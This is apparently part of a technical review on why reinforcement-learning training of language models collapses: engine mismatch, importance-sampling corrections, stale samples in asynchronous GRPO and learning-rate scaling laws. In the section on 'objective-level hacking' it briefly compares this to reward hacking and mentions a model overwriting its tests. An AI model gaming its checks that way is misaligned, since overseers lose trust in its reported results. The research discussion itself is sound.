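If mismatch causes a collapse, compensating for it should prevent the collapse, and compensating only partly should delay it. Researchers have tried several such fixes, and the pattern of successes and failures helps identify the cause.

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's gradient by

min( π_train / π_rollout, C )

where both probabilities use the weights that generated the rollout and C is a cap, often 2 or 3. Tokens that the inference engine produces too often lose weight, and tokens that it produces too rarely gain weight up to the cap. In GRPO with recomputed probabilities, multiplying by this factor cancels the training engine's older probability and puts the inference engine's in its place, except where the cap applies. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the researchers' later paper,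 reports that the correction stabilizes training even when the rollouts use a heavily reduced number format.

Other groups found that it only postponed the collapse. Qi and colleagues designed a test in which failure is hard to blame on the data. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 40 attempts at each problem in MATH, a standard problem set, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model can already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They ran the test in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

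| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Yes |
| GRPO, truncated correction per token | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Yes |
| GRPO, masked correction per response | BF16 | 95% | No |
| Policy gradient, uncapped correction per response | FP16 | 99% | No |

The per-token correction only changes the weight given to tokens on which the engines disagree, so the extra accuracy before the collapse is evidence that the disagreement was harming training. A plausible reason the correction eventually failed is that it adjusts for the probability of each token given the earlier text, but not for how likely the training engine would have been to generate that earlier text, which also came from the inference engine.

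A correction for the whole response does account for it, by multiplying the ratios of all the tokens and applying the product to the response. Liu and colleagues proposed a masked version, which discards a response when the product exceeds a limit. In the table, the masked version is the only correction in BF16 that avoided collapse, but the model learned slowly with it.

Training with the uncapped correction is slow because the gaps add up over a response. Li and Liu (2025) show that the correction's variance can grow exponentially with response length. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.01, the average squared weight is about e^(0.0001 × T) for a response of T tokens. At 8,000 tokens this is 2.2, which makes the weighted average about as noisy as an unweighted average of 45% as many responses. At 32,000 tokens it is about 25, and the percentage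 falls to 4%. The correction is still right on average, but a few heavily weighted responses dominate each update. The classical theoretical limits on the error grow with the square of response length, so they are too loose to be useful for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives tighter limits that depend on the worst token in the response, which is an argument for rejecting whole responses.

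The LongCat team had less success with these corrections. A truncated version and a masked version each delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. The team also warns that an average over the response can hide an outlier. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a gap of −3.7 on one token shifts the average by only 0.0037. Their filter instead discards a response if the sampling and training software's probabilities for any token differ by more than a set amount. They combined it with a second filter that discards responses with unusually high entropy, and rewards then rose steadily. Because the team used both filters together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the mismatch.

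The VeXact study offers a cleaner comparison because the researchers could compare each correction with a run that had no mismatch. They rejected responses using one of two ratios. The first compares the two engines under the same weights. The second compares the current model with the older one in the inference engine, so it also reflects how far training has moved the model. Rejecting by the first ratio gave higher reward. If the rejected responses had been harmful mainly because the model had moved too far, the second ratio should have worked at least as well. Combining the first ratio with truncated importance sampling brought the reward close to that of the VeXact run.

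Calibrated importance sampling, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, starts from a flaw in any fixed cap. They express the disagreement as ε, the difference between the two engines' log-odds for a token. The importance ratio is then

π_train / π_rollout = p + (1 − p)·e^ε

where p is the training engine's probability. Take ε = 1, which means that the odds differ by a factor of 2.7. If p is 0.99, the ratio is 1.02. If p is 0.1, it is 2.5. A cap of 2 would trim the second token and leave the first untouched, although the engines disagree equally about both.

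In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of ε changed by less than a factor of two between tokens with nearly certain predictions and tokens with very uncertain ones, which supported treating ε as the basic quantity. The new method therefore limits e^ε to 1 + λ for all tokens, where the developer sets λ. The limit on the ratio becomes 1 + λ(1 − p), which is tight for confident predictions and loose for uncertain ones.

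On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections compared. Leaving the ratio uncapped is risky in these models because of rare, very large disagreements. In the same work, these disagreements made the theoretical limit on the uncapped correction's error more than 20 times the limit without any correction on one trained model. The benchmark results show that mismatch reduces accuracy and that a better-shaped cap recovers some of the loss, but they are less direct evidence about collapse.

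### Making the engines agree

Removing the mismatch at its source is a stronger test of the cause than compensating for it afterwards. Qi and colleagues targeted the source by switching from BF16 to FP16. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. FP16's finer rounding makes differences in the order of addition matter less. On long responses, the total log-ratio between the engines was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

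FP16 runs were more stable and reached higher rewards than BF16 runs across several models and methods. A BF16 run with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, collapsed after about 600 steps, and a BF16 run of the three-billion-parameter OctoThinker model became unstable after about 150. The matching FP16 runs stayed stable. The correction methods also performed almost equally well in FP16, as expected if they had been compensating for mismatch.

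FP16 changes the training calculation as well as the agreement between the engines, so the improvement could come from more accurate gradients. Two other results make this less likely. Qi and colleagues left the training engine in BF16 and ran only the inference engine in FP32, a 32-bit format. The run became fully stable, although inference took nearly three times as long. They also found little difference in the untrained model's accuracy across all three formats, so higher precision was not simply improving the rollouts.

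Lower precision can also help if both engines use it. LMSYS found that running both sampling and training in FP8 was more stable than sampling in FP8 and training in BF16, even though FP8 is the coarser format. Together, these results suggest that the instability comes from disagreement between the engines rather than from coarse arithmetic.

Deterministic kernels can remove the disagreement entirely. Thinking Machines supplied kernels that give the same result for a response whatever else is in the batch. Two engines can each be consistent in this way and still differ from each other, so the vLLM and TorchTitan teams checked every kernel in both programs and imported vLLM's operations into the training engine. In a run of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the KL divergence between the engines was exactly zero at every step, and the model reached a higher reward within 100 steps than with mismatched kernels,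 but the matched run was 2.4 times slower. Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to engines that divide the model over different numbers of GPUs, and also report higher rewards.

Jiang's result is an exception. IsoExec aligned vLLM with Megatron, another training engine, for a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which made each step take 25% longer. Reward did not improve meaningfully over 50 steps. This is compatible with the VeXact study, where the vLLM run of a similar model improved for 280 steps before it declined. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. But reward can fall much sooner. Jiang relays a report from Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, about a run of the model GLM-5.2 in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and reward collapsed around step 20. A run with matched engines had no clipped tokens and stayed stable.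 How soon a mismatch shows up in the reward curve depends on its size and on the rest of the set-up, and 50 steps without a decline are too few to conclude that a run is safe.

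## Why does the mismatch grow during training, and is that a form of hacking?

In many runs, the rounding errors between the training and inference engines grow, even though the inference engine receives the new weights after every training step, so both engines always run the same model. Dong and colleagues measured the mismatch at each step as the standard deviation, over all tokens, of the ratio between the two engines' probabilities. In a GRPO run of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266. In a seven-billion-parameter model without expert routing, it rose only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 over the same range of updates.

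A change in the model's confidence can also change this figure. Yu and colleagues showed in their work on calibrated importance sampling that the same disagreement between engines shifts the ratio less when a prediction is confident. Entropy fell during the 30B run, so the model was becoming more confident, which should have made the figure smaller. The engines were therefore probably disagreeing more.

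Researchers have proposed two explanations. Dong and colleagues argue that the mismatch changes the optimizer's objective, and that optimizing the changed objective widens the mismatch. They call this objective-level hacking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, treat the growth as a problem with the optimization process, in which noisy gradients and large steps move the weights into regions where rounding errors matter more.

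### An unintended term in the objective

Let ρ be the training engine's probability for a token divided by the inference engine's, both under the weights that generated the rollouts. Let X be the token's contribution to the GRPO objective, which is its importance ratio times its advantage, divided by the group size and the response length. Leaving out clipping, the intended objective J and the actual objective J′ are

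J = E_train[ Σ X ]  and  J′ = E_infer[ Σ X ]

where E_train and E_infer are averages over responses sampled from each engine's distribution. An average over the inference engine's tokens can be rewritten as an average over the training engine's tokens if each one is weighted by 1/ρ. The difference between the objectives is then

J′ − J ≈ E_train[ Σ X · (1/ρ − 1) ]

For any given earlier text, the average of 1/ρ over the training engine's distribution is exactly 1, because the inference engine's probabilities add up to 1. The factor in brackets therefore averages zero, and the average of its product with X is a covariance:

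J′ − J ≈ Σ Cov_train( X, 1/ρ )

The result is approximate because the weighting corrects each token but not the text before it, and because each advantage depends on the other responses in the group.

Suppose the training engine gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the inference engine gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The first token has an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Then 1/ρ is 1.1 for the first token and 0.9 for the second. If we ignore division by group size and length, the intended objective is 0 at the start of the update and the actual one is 0.1. The extra term would average out to zero if the engines' errors were unrelated to which tokens earn high advantages.

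Dong and colleagues infer that training can optimise this term by favouring tokens to which the inference engine gives too much probability when the advantage is positive, and doing the opposite when it is negative. The derivation shows that the bias exists, but not that the mismatch grows. During an update, ρ is a fixed number computed from the old weights, so the gradient does not directly increase the mismatch. Any growth must come from the effect of many biased updates on later rounding errors, which only experiments can show.

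### Experiments with token weights

If a biased objective drives the mismatch's growth, reweighting individual tokens should speed it up or slow it down, even if the two engines stay the same. Dong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with the DAPO math problems.

| Method | Change | Growth of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Truncated importance sampling added | Slower, but still present |
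| GRPO | Upper clipping limit lowered from 1.28 to 1.24 and 1.20 | Faster with each reduction |
| Sequence-level clipping | None | No abnormal growth |
| Sequence-level clipping | Tokens with probability below 0.1 weighted by 1.2, 2 or 3 | Growth returns, faster with larger weights |
| Sequence-level clipping | The same tokens weighted by 0 | Growth returns |
| Sequence-level clipping | Every token given a random weight averaging 1, with standard deviation 0.2 | No abnormal growth |

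Truncated importance sampling corrects only the weights in the objective, not the engines, so the slower growth of the mismatch is evidence that the bias contributes to it. Validation accuracy also improved.

The clipping result is surprising because developers use clipping to keep training stable. Clipping gives some tokens a weight of zero, which also biases the objective. Because the experimenters chose the clipping limits, the runs are evidence that the limit affects the mismatch's growth, but they don't isolate the reason, since a tighter limit also holds back rare tokens and changes entropy. With the tightest limit, the share of clipped tokens rose from 0.24% at the fourth update to 0.35% at the 400th, but this is weaker evidence because growing mismatch can itself cause more clipping.

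Sequence-level clipping, from a method called GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response and keeps or drops all its tokens together. At the updates that Dong and colleagues list, its clipping rate was between 8.5% and 15%, far higher than with token-level clipping. The mismatch still did not grow abnormally, so the amount of clipping can't fully explain the growth. Unequal treatment of tokens within a response could explain it, but GSPO also differs from GRPO in its importance ratio.

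The Ling Team reports a similar effect in *Every Step Evolves* (2025). Its correction, IcePop, drops tokens when the ratio of their probabilities in the two engines falls outside a set range. Ring-mini-2.0 trained stably with a range of 0.5 to 5, but narrowing it to 0.5 to 2 immediately destabilized training and sharply increased the mismatch. The dropped tokens tended to have high entropy, so here too the stricter filter mostly removed one kind of token.

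The strongest causal evidence comes from injecting weights into a stable baseline that used sequence-level clipping. Increasing the weight of rare tokens by 20% made the mismatch grow again. Random weights that typically differed from 1 by 20% did not, even though they applied to every token. Over 10,000 tokens, independent random weights with that spread average to within about 0.002 of 1, whereas a consistent 20% increase for rare tokens never averages out. The comparison rules out weight noise of this size as the cause, but not much larger noise.

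Some of the measured growth in the runs with extra weight on rare tokens may reflect falling confidence, because entropy rose sharply in those runs. The weights were also injected artificially, so these runs show that a consistent distortion can make the mismatch grow, but not how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from such a distortion. Dong and colleagues also tracked an approximation of the extra term under doubled weights and found that it increased during training. This is only correlational evidence, since many quantities change as a run deteriorates.

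They suggest that a feedback loop increases the mismatch in the later stages of training. Suppose the training engine gives a rare token a probability of 1%, and the inference engine is equally likely to give it 0.5% or 1.5%. The token is sampled three times as often in the second case, so most of its appearances in the rollouts come from cases where the inference engine gave it too high a probability. Across all its appearances, the average of 1/ρ, the inference probability divided by the training probability, is 1.25 instead of 1. A larger mismatch increases this distortion, which biases the next updates further. In their experience, going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse.

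### Drift toward the inference engine

Marek and Ryabinin (2026) identify a simpler part of the bias in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. If every response earns a reward of 1 and the method subtracts no baseline, there is nothing to learn, and the average update is zero when the training and inference engines are identical. When they mismatch, the average update pulls the training engine's probabilities toward the inference engine's.

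The training engine's target keeps moving, because the inference engine receives the new weights after each step. A fixed target would be harmless, since the training engine would reach it and stop. But if the inference engine's rounding always makes a certain token slightly too likely, the training engine raises that token's probability, the inference engine raises it again after the weights are copied, and the gap remains. The token becomes steadily more common for reasons unrelated to reward. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. Subtracting the group's average reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage partway through a response is usually not zero.

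For a fixed earlier text, the average update is

E[R · s] = E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

where R is the reward or advantage, s is the gradient of the token's log-probability in the training engine, and the averages are over tokens from the inference engine. The first term is drift and the second carries the learning signal. Score centering subtracts E[s] from each token's gradient, which removes drift without using importance ratios.

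Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding a small random offset to the sampler's weights and keeping it fixed throughout training. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles, truncated importance sampling was stable with the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with a larger one and step 40 with the largest. Score centering stayed stable with all three. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler that stored its memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits. Score centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

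This is good evidence that a systematic bias can cause collapse, although the researchers made the mismatch unusually severe to get results quickly. Because the offset was fixed, the result also shows that damage can accumulate without the gap growing. It is less clear why the gap grows. *Every Step Evolves* contains a theorem in which the mismatch, once above a threshold, grows by a factor of at least 1 + cμ/2 at each step, where μ is the learning rate and c measures the strength of the bias. But the theorem assumes that the bias points toward greater mismatch, so it does not explain why this happens.

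### The learning-rate explanation

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with one update per batch, so every importance ratio in the clipping rule was 1 and clipping could not have caused the mismatch to grow. In the 4B run, the mismatch began rising sharply at about step 300, when validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm had also been rising. Because the useful gradient should shrink as a model fits its training problems, Zhang and colleagues interpreted this rise as a sign that noise was beginning to dominate the gradient.

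Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch depends on the region of weight space that training has reached. They hypothesize that late in training the weights enter regions where the objective curves sharply, which amplifies rounding errors, but they did not measure the curvature.

Their case for smaller steps rests on a standard inequality. When the learning rate η is small, the expected improvement from one update is at least about

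η · ‖∇J‖² + η · ⟨∇J, bias⟩ − (L η² / 2) · (variance + ‖bias‖²)

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. Halving η halves the progress in the first term and quarters the penalty in the last. The middle term, the effect of a bias along the true gradient, only halves. Smaller steps therefore reduce the harm from noise relative to progress, but not the first-order effect of a consistent bias.

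A low learning rate from the start would waste the early part of training, when large steps are safe, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign. They chose a surge in average response length, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which came near step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for the 8B model. Their theoretical upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. The schedule keeps the initial learning rate until about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, then halves it at that point and after each further period of the same length, until it reaches 10% of the initial value.

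For the 4B model, periods of 125 and 204 steps both prevented the collapse, while 250 steps only delayed it. For the 8B model, 160 steps worked best, and accuracy on AIME 2024 declined with 204. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models, so the experiments don't test whether it holds for other models.

An FP16 run also collapsed, much as the BF16 run did, and the schedule stabilized it too. The FP16 collapse conflicts with the stable FP16 runs of Qi and colleagues. If FP16 made the engines agree much more closely here too, the similar collapse suggests that something other than the initial rounding error was driving it.

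### Testing the two explanations

A lower learning rate slows the growth under either explanation. By the theorem in *Every Step Evolves*, if the learning rate is ten times lower, the mismatch takes about ten times as many steps to double. It is fairer to compare runs whose learning rates add up to the same total over all their steps. Those runs should have similar mismatches if bias alone drives the growth, but if noise drives it, the run with the lower learning rate should have a smaller mismatch.

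The 204-step schedule allows a rough version of this comparison. By step 396, the run's cumulative learning rate matched that of the constant-rate run when it collapsed near step 300. If only the total mattered, the scheduled run should have collapsed around then too. Zhang and colleagues report that it stayed stable, which suggests that step size has a separate effect.

By contrast, another group found that the schedule did not keep training stable with FP8 rollouts, which increase the mismatch (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*). It still raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 50.9% to 52.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. The instability would be expected if FP8 adds a persistent bias that smaller steps don't remove. Decay may also have begun too late, at step 234 for the larger model and 249 for the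 smaller, since a larger mismatch leaves less time before training becomes unstable.

Liang and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each update on validation problems. If the training engine favours the better responses more than the inference engine does, the filter undoes the update, because the apparent gain may not reach the inference engine. In one comparison on Qwen3-4B, the filter rejected 53.5% of updates and training stayed stable. Rejecting 67% at random still ended in collapse, so the filter's success depended on which updates it rejected and not just on how many.

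This result fits a directional bias better than plain noise, but it also complicates Dong and colleagues' account. When the ratios are close to 1, the filter's score is approximately the covariance between advantage and 1/ρ, measured per response. The score rose as the mismatch grew in both models, as objective-level hacking predicts. Yet the filter stabilized training by rejecting updates with low scores, not high ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pursuing a high covariance is itself what ruins the model.

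Together, the experiments give stronger evidence that bias contributes to the damage than that noise alone causes it. The learning rate affects how quickly the damage builds up. Neither group has shown which properties of the weights make the engines disagree more.

### Whether to call it hacking

Dong and colleagues chose the name by analogy with reward hacking. The analogy is partly right, because the optimizer works correctly on an objective that differs from the intended one. Their summary for general readers describes a gradual shift in what training optimizes the model to do, rather than random noise. The VeXact study similarly describes the optimizer as exploiting numerical artifacts.

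But the model has not found a way to earn undeserved reward. The grader scores the responses correctly, and the reward usually falls as the mismatch grows. The extra term is part of the objective that the training engine differentiates, so it never appears in the logged reward, and the rollouts contain no trick that would explain a high score.

The remedies also differ. Repairing the grader would not help, because it has no fault. VeXact prevented the collapse by making the engines agree, while keeping the same grader. But even perfect agreement between the engines would not stop a model from overwriting its tests. Objective-level hacking is therefore a kind of instability, despite its name.

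## How do stale samples and the learning rate produce a rise and then a collapse?

Engine mismatch arises between two programs that hold the same weights. Many training systems create a larger gap between them by letting the inference engine run on old weights, which saves time. In synchronous training, no update can start until the slowest response in the batch is finished, so GPUs sit idle. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out in *Prosperity Before Collapse* that generating even a small batch can take more than 100 minutes when a model works on software-engineering tasks with tools.

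In asynchronous training, the inference engine keeps generating rollouts while the training engine updates the model. The inference engine gets new weights only every so often, so the training engine works on rollouts from an older version of the model. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve competition problems with tools. Its stabilized method, with a lag of up to two updates, matched the accuracy of synchronous training in 169 GPU-hours instead of 420.

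*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits a rollout's staleness into the lag from writing the response and the lag from waiting for the finished response to be used in training. Suppose version 100 of the model writes the first half of a response, version 102 writes the second half, and the training engine has reached version 107 when it uses the response. The tokens were one version old on average when the response was finished, and waiting added five more, so the staleness is six versions.

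Staleness can therefore rise during a run even if no setting changes. In a run of Qwen3-8B, the inference engine produced rollouts faster than the training engine used them, so the backlog grew and rollouts waited longer. Long responses also accumulate more lag while the model generates them, so the stalest samples tend to come from harder problems. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum allowed lag, larger values slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates.

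### Why old samples bias the update

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, derive a limit on the bias when the inference engine receives new weights every S updates. If k updates have passed since the last refresh and the learning rate is a constant η, then

size of the bias ≤ C · (distance between the old and new weights) ≤ C · U · kη

where U limits the optimizer's step before the learning rate scales it, and C measures how strongly old samples distort the gradient. The limit climbs after each refresh and drops back to zero at the next one. Because k runs from 0 to S − 1, its average is (S − 1)/2. A lag of 16 updates at a low learning rate can therefore do as little harm as a lag of 8 at twice the rate.

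GRPO's importance ratio only partly corrects for stale samples. It corrects each token's probability but not the probability of the text before it, as with engine mismatch, and clipping removes some tokens from the update. The advantages also depend on how often the old model succeeded. Song and colleagues show this with a simplified calculation that uses whole-response ratios and no clipping.

In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the update by 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the success rate of the model that wrote the responses. If the old model solves a problem 10% of the time and the current model solves it 30% of the time, the stale samples give a multiplier of 3.33, while fresh samples would give 2.18. The stale update is about 50% too large and pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. Above a success rate of one half, the error reverses.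 If the old model succeeds 70% of the time and the current model 90%, the stale samples give 2.18 and fresh samples would give 3.33, so the update is too small.

Stale samples also let negative updates to a token continue after the model has learned to avoid it. With fresh samples, the token soon stops appearing, so the updates stop. An old copy of the model keeps producing the token, and each appearance can lower its probability in the trained model again. Marek and Ryabinin tested the extreme case, in which the sampler never receives new weights. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles with three ways of scoring, and only the one without negative values was stable. GRPO produces negative advantages in every group that contains both successes and failures.

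### The rise is real learning

A model trained on stale samples can improve a great deal before it collapses. Zheng and colleagues trained models on rollouts that were at least 256 updates old, using each rollout once. With ordinary GRPO, training was stable but slow, and test accuracy ended up lower than with fresh samples. When they turned off clipping, the model did much better at first, sometimes as well as with fresh samples, and then collapsed. They call this "prosperity before collapse". The early gains were in test accuracy, so they came from improved skill rather than an exploit.

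Clipping slowed learning because it removed useful tokens. Among 90 million training tokens from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tokens with ratios furthest from 1 also had the highest average entropy. These are the points in a solution where the model's next-token predictions are least certain, and so where it has the most to learn.

Zheng and colleagues then limited the average of (log r)², where r is a token's importance ratio, to 0.04 over each batch by removing the most extreme tokens. Squaring keeps ratios above and below 1 from cancelling out. This method removed only 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% under ordinary clipping, and training was stable, with the model about as accurate as one trained on fresh samples. Since removing so few tokens prevented the collapse, a very small part of the batch seems to be mostly responsible for it.

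Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, widened the clipping band from between 0.8 and 1.2 to between 0 and 5, which again restored strong early learning. They traced the later collapse to the text that follows tokens with a low ratio and a negative advantage. The current model would rarely write that text, so it generates few fresh samples that could correct a bad update there. An old sampler keeps supplying these low-ratio, negative-advantage tokens after the model has learned to avoid them.

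*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a case in which validation accuracy rose to its peak and began to fall before the sampler received any new weights. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K and refreshed the sampler every 96 updates. Validation accuracy peaked at 73% to 74%, began to drop after update 80, and ended at 11%, 28% and 10% in three runs with different data orders. Until update 96, all the rollouts came from the initial model, so the rise and the first part of the fall could show up only in the validation checks, which used the current weights, and not in the training reward.

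Clipping had no effect in those runs because the software recomputed the older probabilities with the training engine and made only one update per batch. The logged clip fraction stayed at zero, which looks healthy, even as the KL divergence between the sampler and the current model reached 7 to 9 per token. At that level, a typical sampled token was at least a thousand times less likely under the current model than under the sampler. With truncated importance sampling, which uses the sampler's own probabilities, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%.

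In a separate training program, Pan also found a fault whose effect could be mistaken for that of staleness. The program was supposed to delay each batch by 32 updates, but it trained on the first batch 33 times while its queue was filling. All four runs with truncated importance sampling fell to zero reward after update 50, well after the repetition had ended. Two runs with the same delay but a new batch at every update reached a reward of 0.70. The log recorded the age of each batch correctly but did not identify the batch.

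### The two collapse laws

Song and colleagues measured how staleness and the learning rate together affect training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 256 prompts and was used for one update. They tested every combination of three refresh intervals and four constant learning rates, and kept everything else the same. The two models gave identical results. The table shows how many updates each run had completed when they recorded its collapse.

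| Updates between refreshes (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on Sη, the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, refreshing every 8 updates gives Sη = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and a stable run. Refreshing every 16 updates doubles Sη to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the run collapses at update 160. Every run in the table with Sη at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Keeping a run stable after doubling the refresh interval therefore means halving the learning rate.

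The learning rate alone determines when a run collapses. In all nine collapsing settings, the number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Waiting longer between refreshes did not make the unstable runs collapse sooner.

A lower learning rate can therefore make an unstable run look stable. With a refresh every 32 updates, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Someone who stopped the slower run at update 250 might have concluded that the lower rate had prevented the collapse. In the 3B model, unstable runs could improve in both training reward and validation accuracy before losing those gains, so the improvement would have looked convincing.

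A slightly larger cut in the learning rate did work. Song and colleagues trained the 3B model with the same refresh interval in four runs, at learning rates from 8 × 10⁻⁸ down to 5 × 10⁻⁸. If these runs had followed the same timing, they would have collapsed between updates 400 and 640, but all four were still stable after about 1,400. For that model and interval, the product of learning rate and refresh interval at the boundary is therefore between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

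Qwen3-8B, trained on the DAPO problems with a refresh every 16 updates, collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 for the three higher learning rates. The number of updates before collapse was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but the product of the two was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, twice that of the Llama models. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the run was still stable after about 800 updates. The larger product can't be attributed to the model alone because the problems also differed. These runs also used only one refresh interval, so they can't establish whether the timing is independent of S.

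### How far the laws can be trusted

Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only at multiples of S, because the reward comes from rollouts and the model that generates them changes only at a refresh. The collapse times in the table are therefore approximate. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the run with S = 32 was recorded as collapsing at its first refresh. The current model could have failed at any point in the first 32 updates, and the reward curve would have shown no rise. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, the recorded time is 160 for both S = 16 and S = 32, but the collapse could have happened between 144 and 160 for S = 16 and between 128 and 160 for S = 32, so the true times could still depend somewhat on S.

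If the current model deteriorates gradually over 32 updates, the reward curve stays level until the refresh and then drops. An abrupt fall in such a run is therefore not evidence that the model failed abruptly.

The main sweep used one seed per setting, so Song and colleagues repeated the 3B runs at S = 32 with three seeds to check whether the results were due to chance. At each of the four higher learning rates, all three runs collapsed at the same refresh. The collapses could still have been up to 32 updates apart, but the average rewards before the collapse also agreed to within 0.02, and at 2 × 10⁻⁷ all three runs had the same partial drop one refresh earlier. At the four lower rates, all three runs were stable for 500 updates. For this model and interval, chance differences between runs mattered very little.

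None of the runs corrected for staleness beyond GRPO's clipping, so the laws may not hold for systems with further corrections. It is also unclear whether the clipping was active. The paper's formula divides by the sampler's probability, but its list of settings gives the clipping band without saying which engine supplied the older probabilities. The runs used the same training framework as Pan, also with one update per batch, so if the training engine supplied those probabilities, clipping was inactive here too.

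The constants don't carry over to other set-ups. When Pan refreshed the sampler every 64 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the product of the two was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, forty times the lowest product at which the Llama models collapsed. None of the three uncorrected runs collapsed within 100 updates, although a longer run fell from a peak of 82% to 72% by update 300. A developer would have to measure the boundary for each new model and set of problems.

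The inverse relation with the learning rate is also weak evidence about the cause of a particular collapse. An exploit's growth slows in the same proportion, so halving the rate would roughly double the time to a sudden change whether the cause was staleness or an exploit. The effect of S at a fixed learning rate is more specific to staleness. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares two runs that differ only in lag, and the evaluation score collapsed with a lag of 8 but not with a lag of 1.

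### A proposed mechanism

Song and colleagues attribute both laws to feedback. Part of each update depends on how far the model has moved since the last refresh. If that part reinforces the movement strongly enough to stand out from the gradient noise, the model keeps moving in the same direction through many refreshes. The feedback is proportional to the average lag times the learning rate, so the boundary lies at a roughly constant value of Sη.

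Above the boundary, AdamW's rescaling limits how fast the weights move, because a larger gradient in the same direction does not produce a much larger step. The weights then move about the same distance per unit of learning rate, whatever the refresh interval. The model collapses when its weights are so far from their starting values that the GRPO objective is no longer a reliable guide, and they reach that distance when the learning rate summed over all steps reaches a fixed total.

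The mechanism also explains why a run just below the boundary goes so long without collapsing. Suppose every optimizer step has size 1 before the learning rate scales it. If all steps point the same way, 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ move a weight by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the steps point in random directions, they typically move it by only 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and moving it by 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 102,000 updates.

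The theory assumes that the feedback reinforces the movement and that the movement keeps its direction after each refresh. Song and colleagues list measurements that would test both assumptions, but did not carry them out. So far, the only evidence for the mechanism is that it fits the observed laws well.

### Does gradient alignment give early warning?

If the collapse comes from updates that keep moving in one direction, successive gradients should start to point in similar directions beforehand. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A hundred steps of length 1 in the same direction end 100 from the starting point, while a hundred at right angles to each other end 10 from it.

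Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found a clear warning of this kind when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH. With fresh samples, the cosine stayed close to zero. With a lag of 8 updates, it spiked around step 180 and reward collapsed around step 220. With a lag of 16, it rose by step 80 and reward collapsed around step 150. They describe this alignment as a leading indicator of collapse and probably a cause.

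The scaling-law study, which shares an author with *GAC*, found the cosine much less useful. Well above the stability boundary, the cosine was high for much of the run, as Xu and colleagues would expect. Close to the boundary, at S = 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, it fell in all three seeds to about 0.05 after the initial climb in reward and rose again only shortly before the collapse. Stable runs also had high values early on, while reward was climbing. A high cosine can therefore be harmless, and a long stretch of low values doesn't show that a run is safe.

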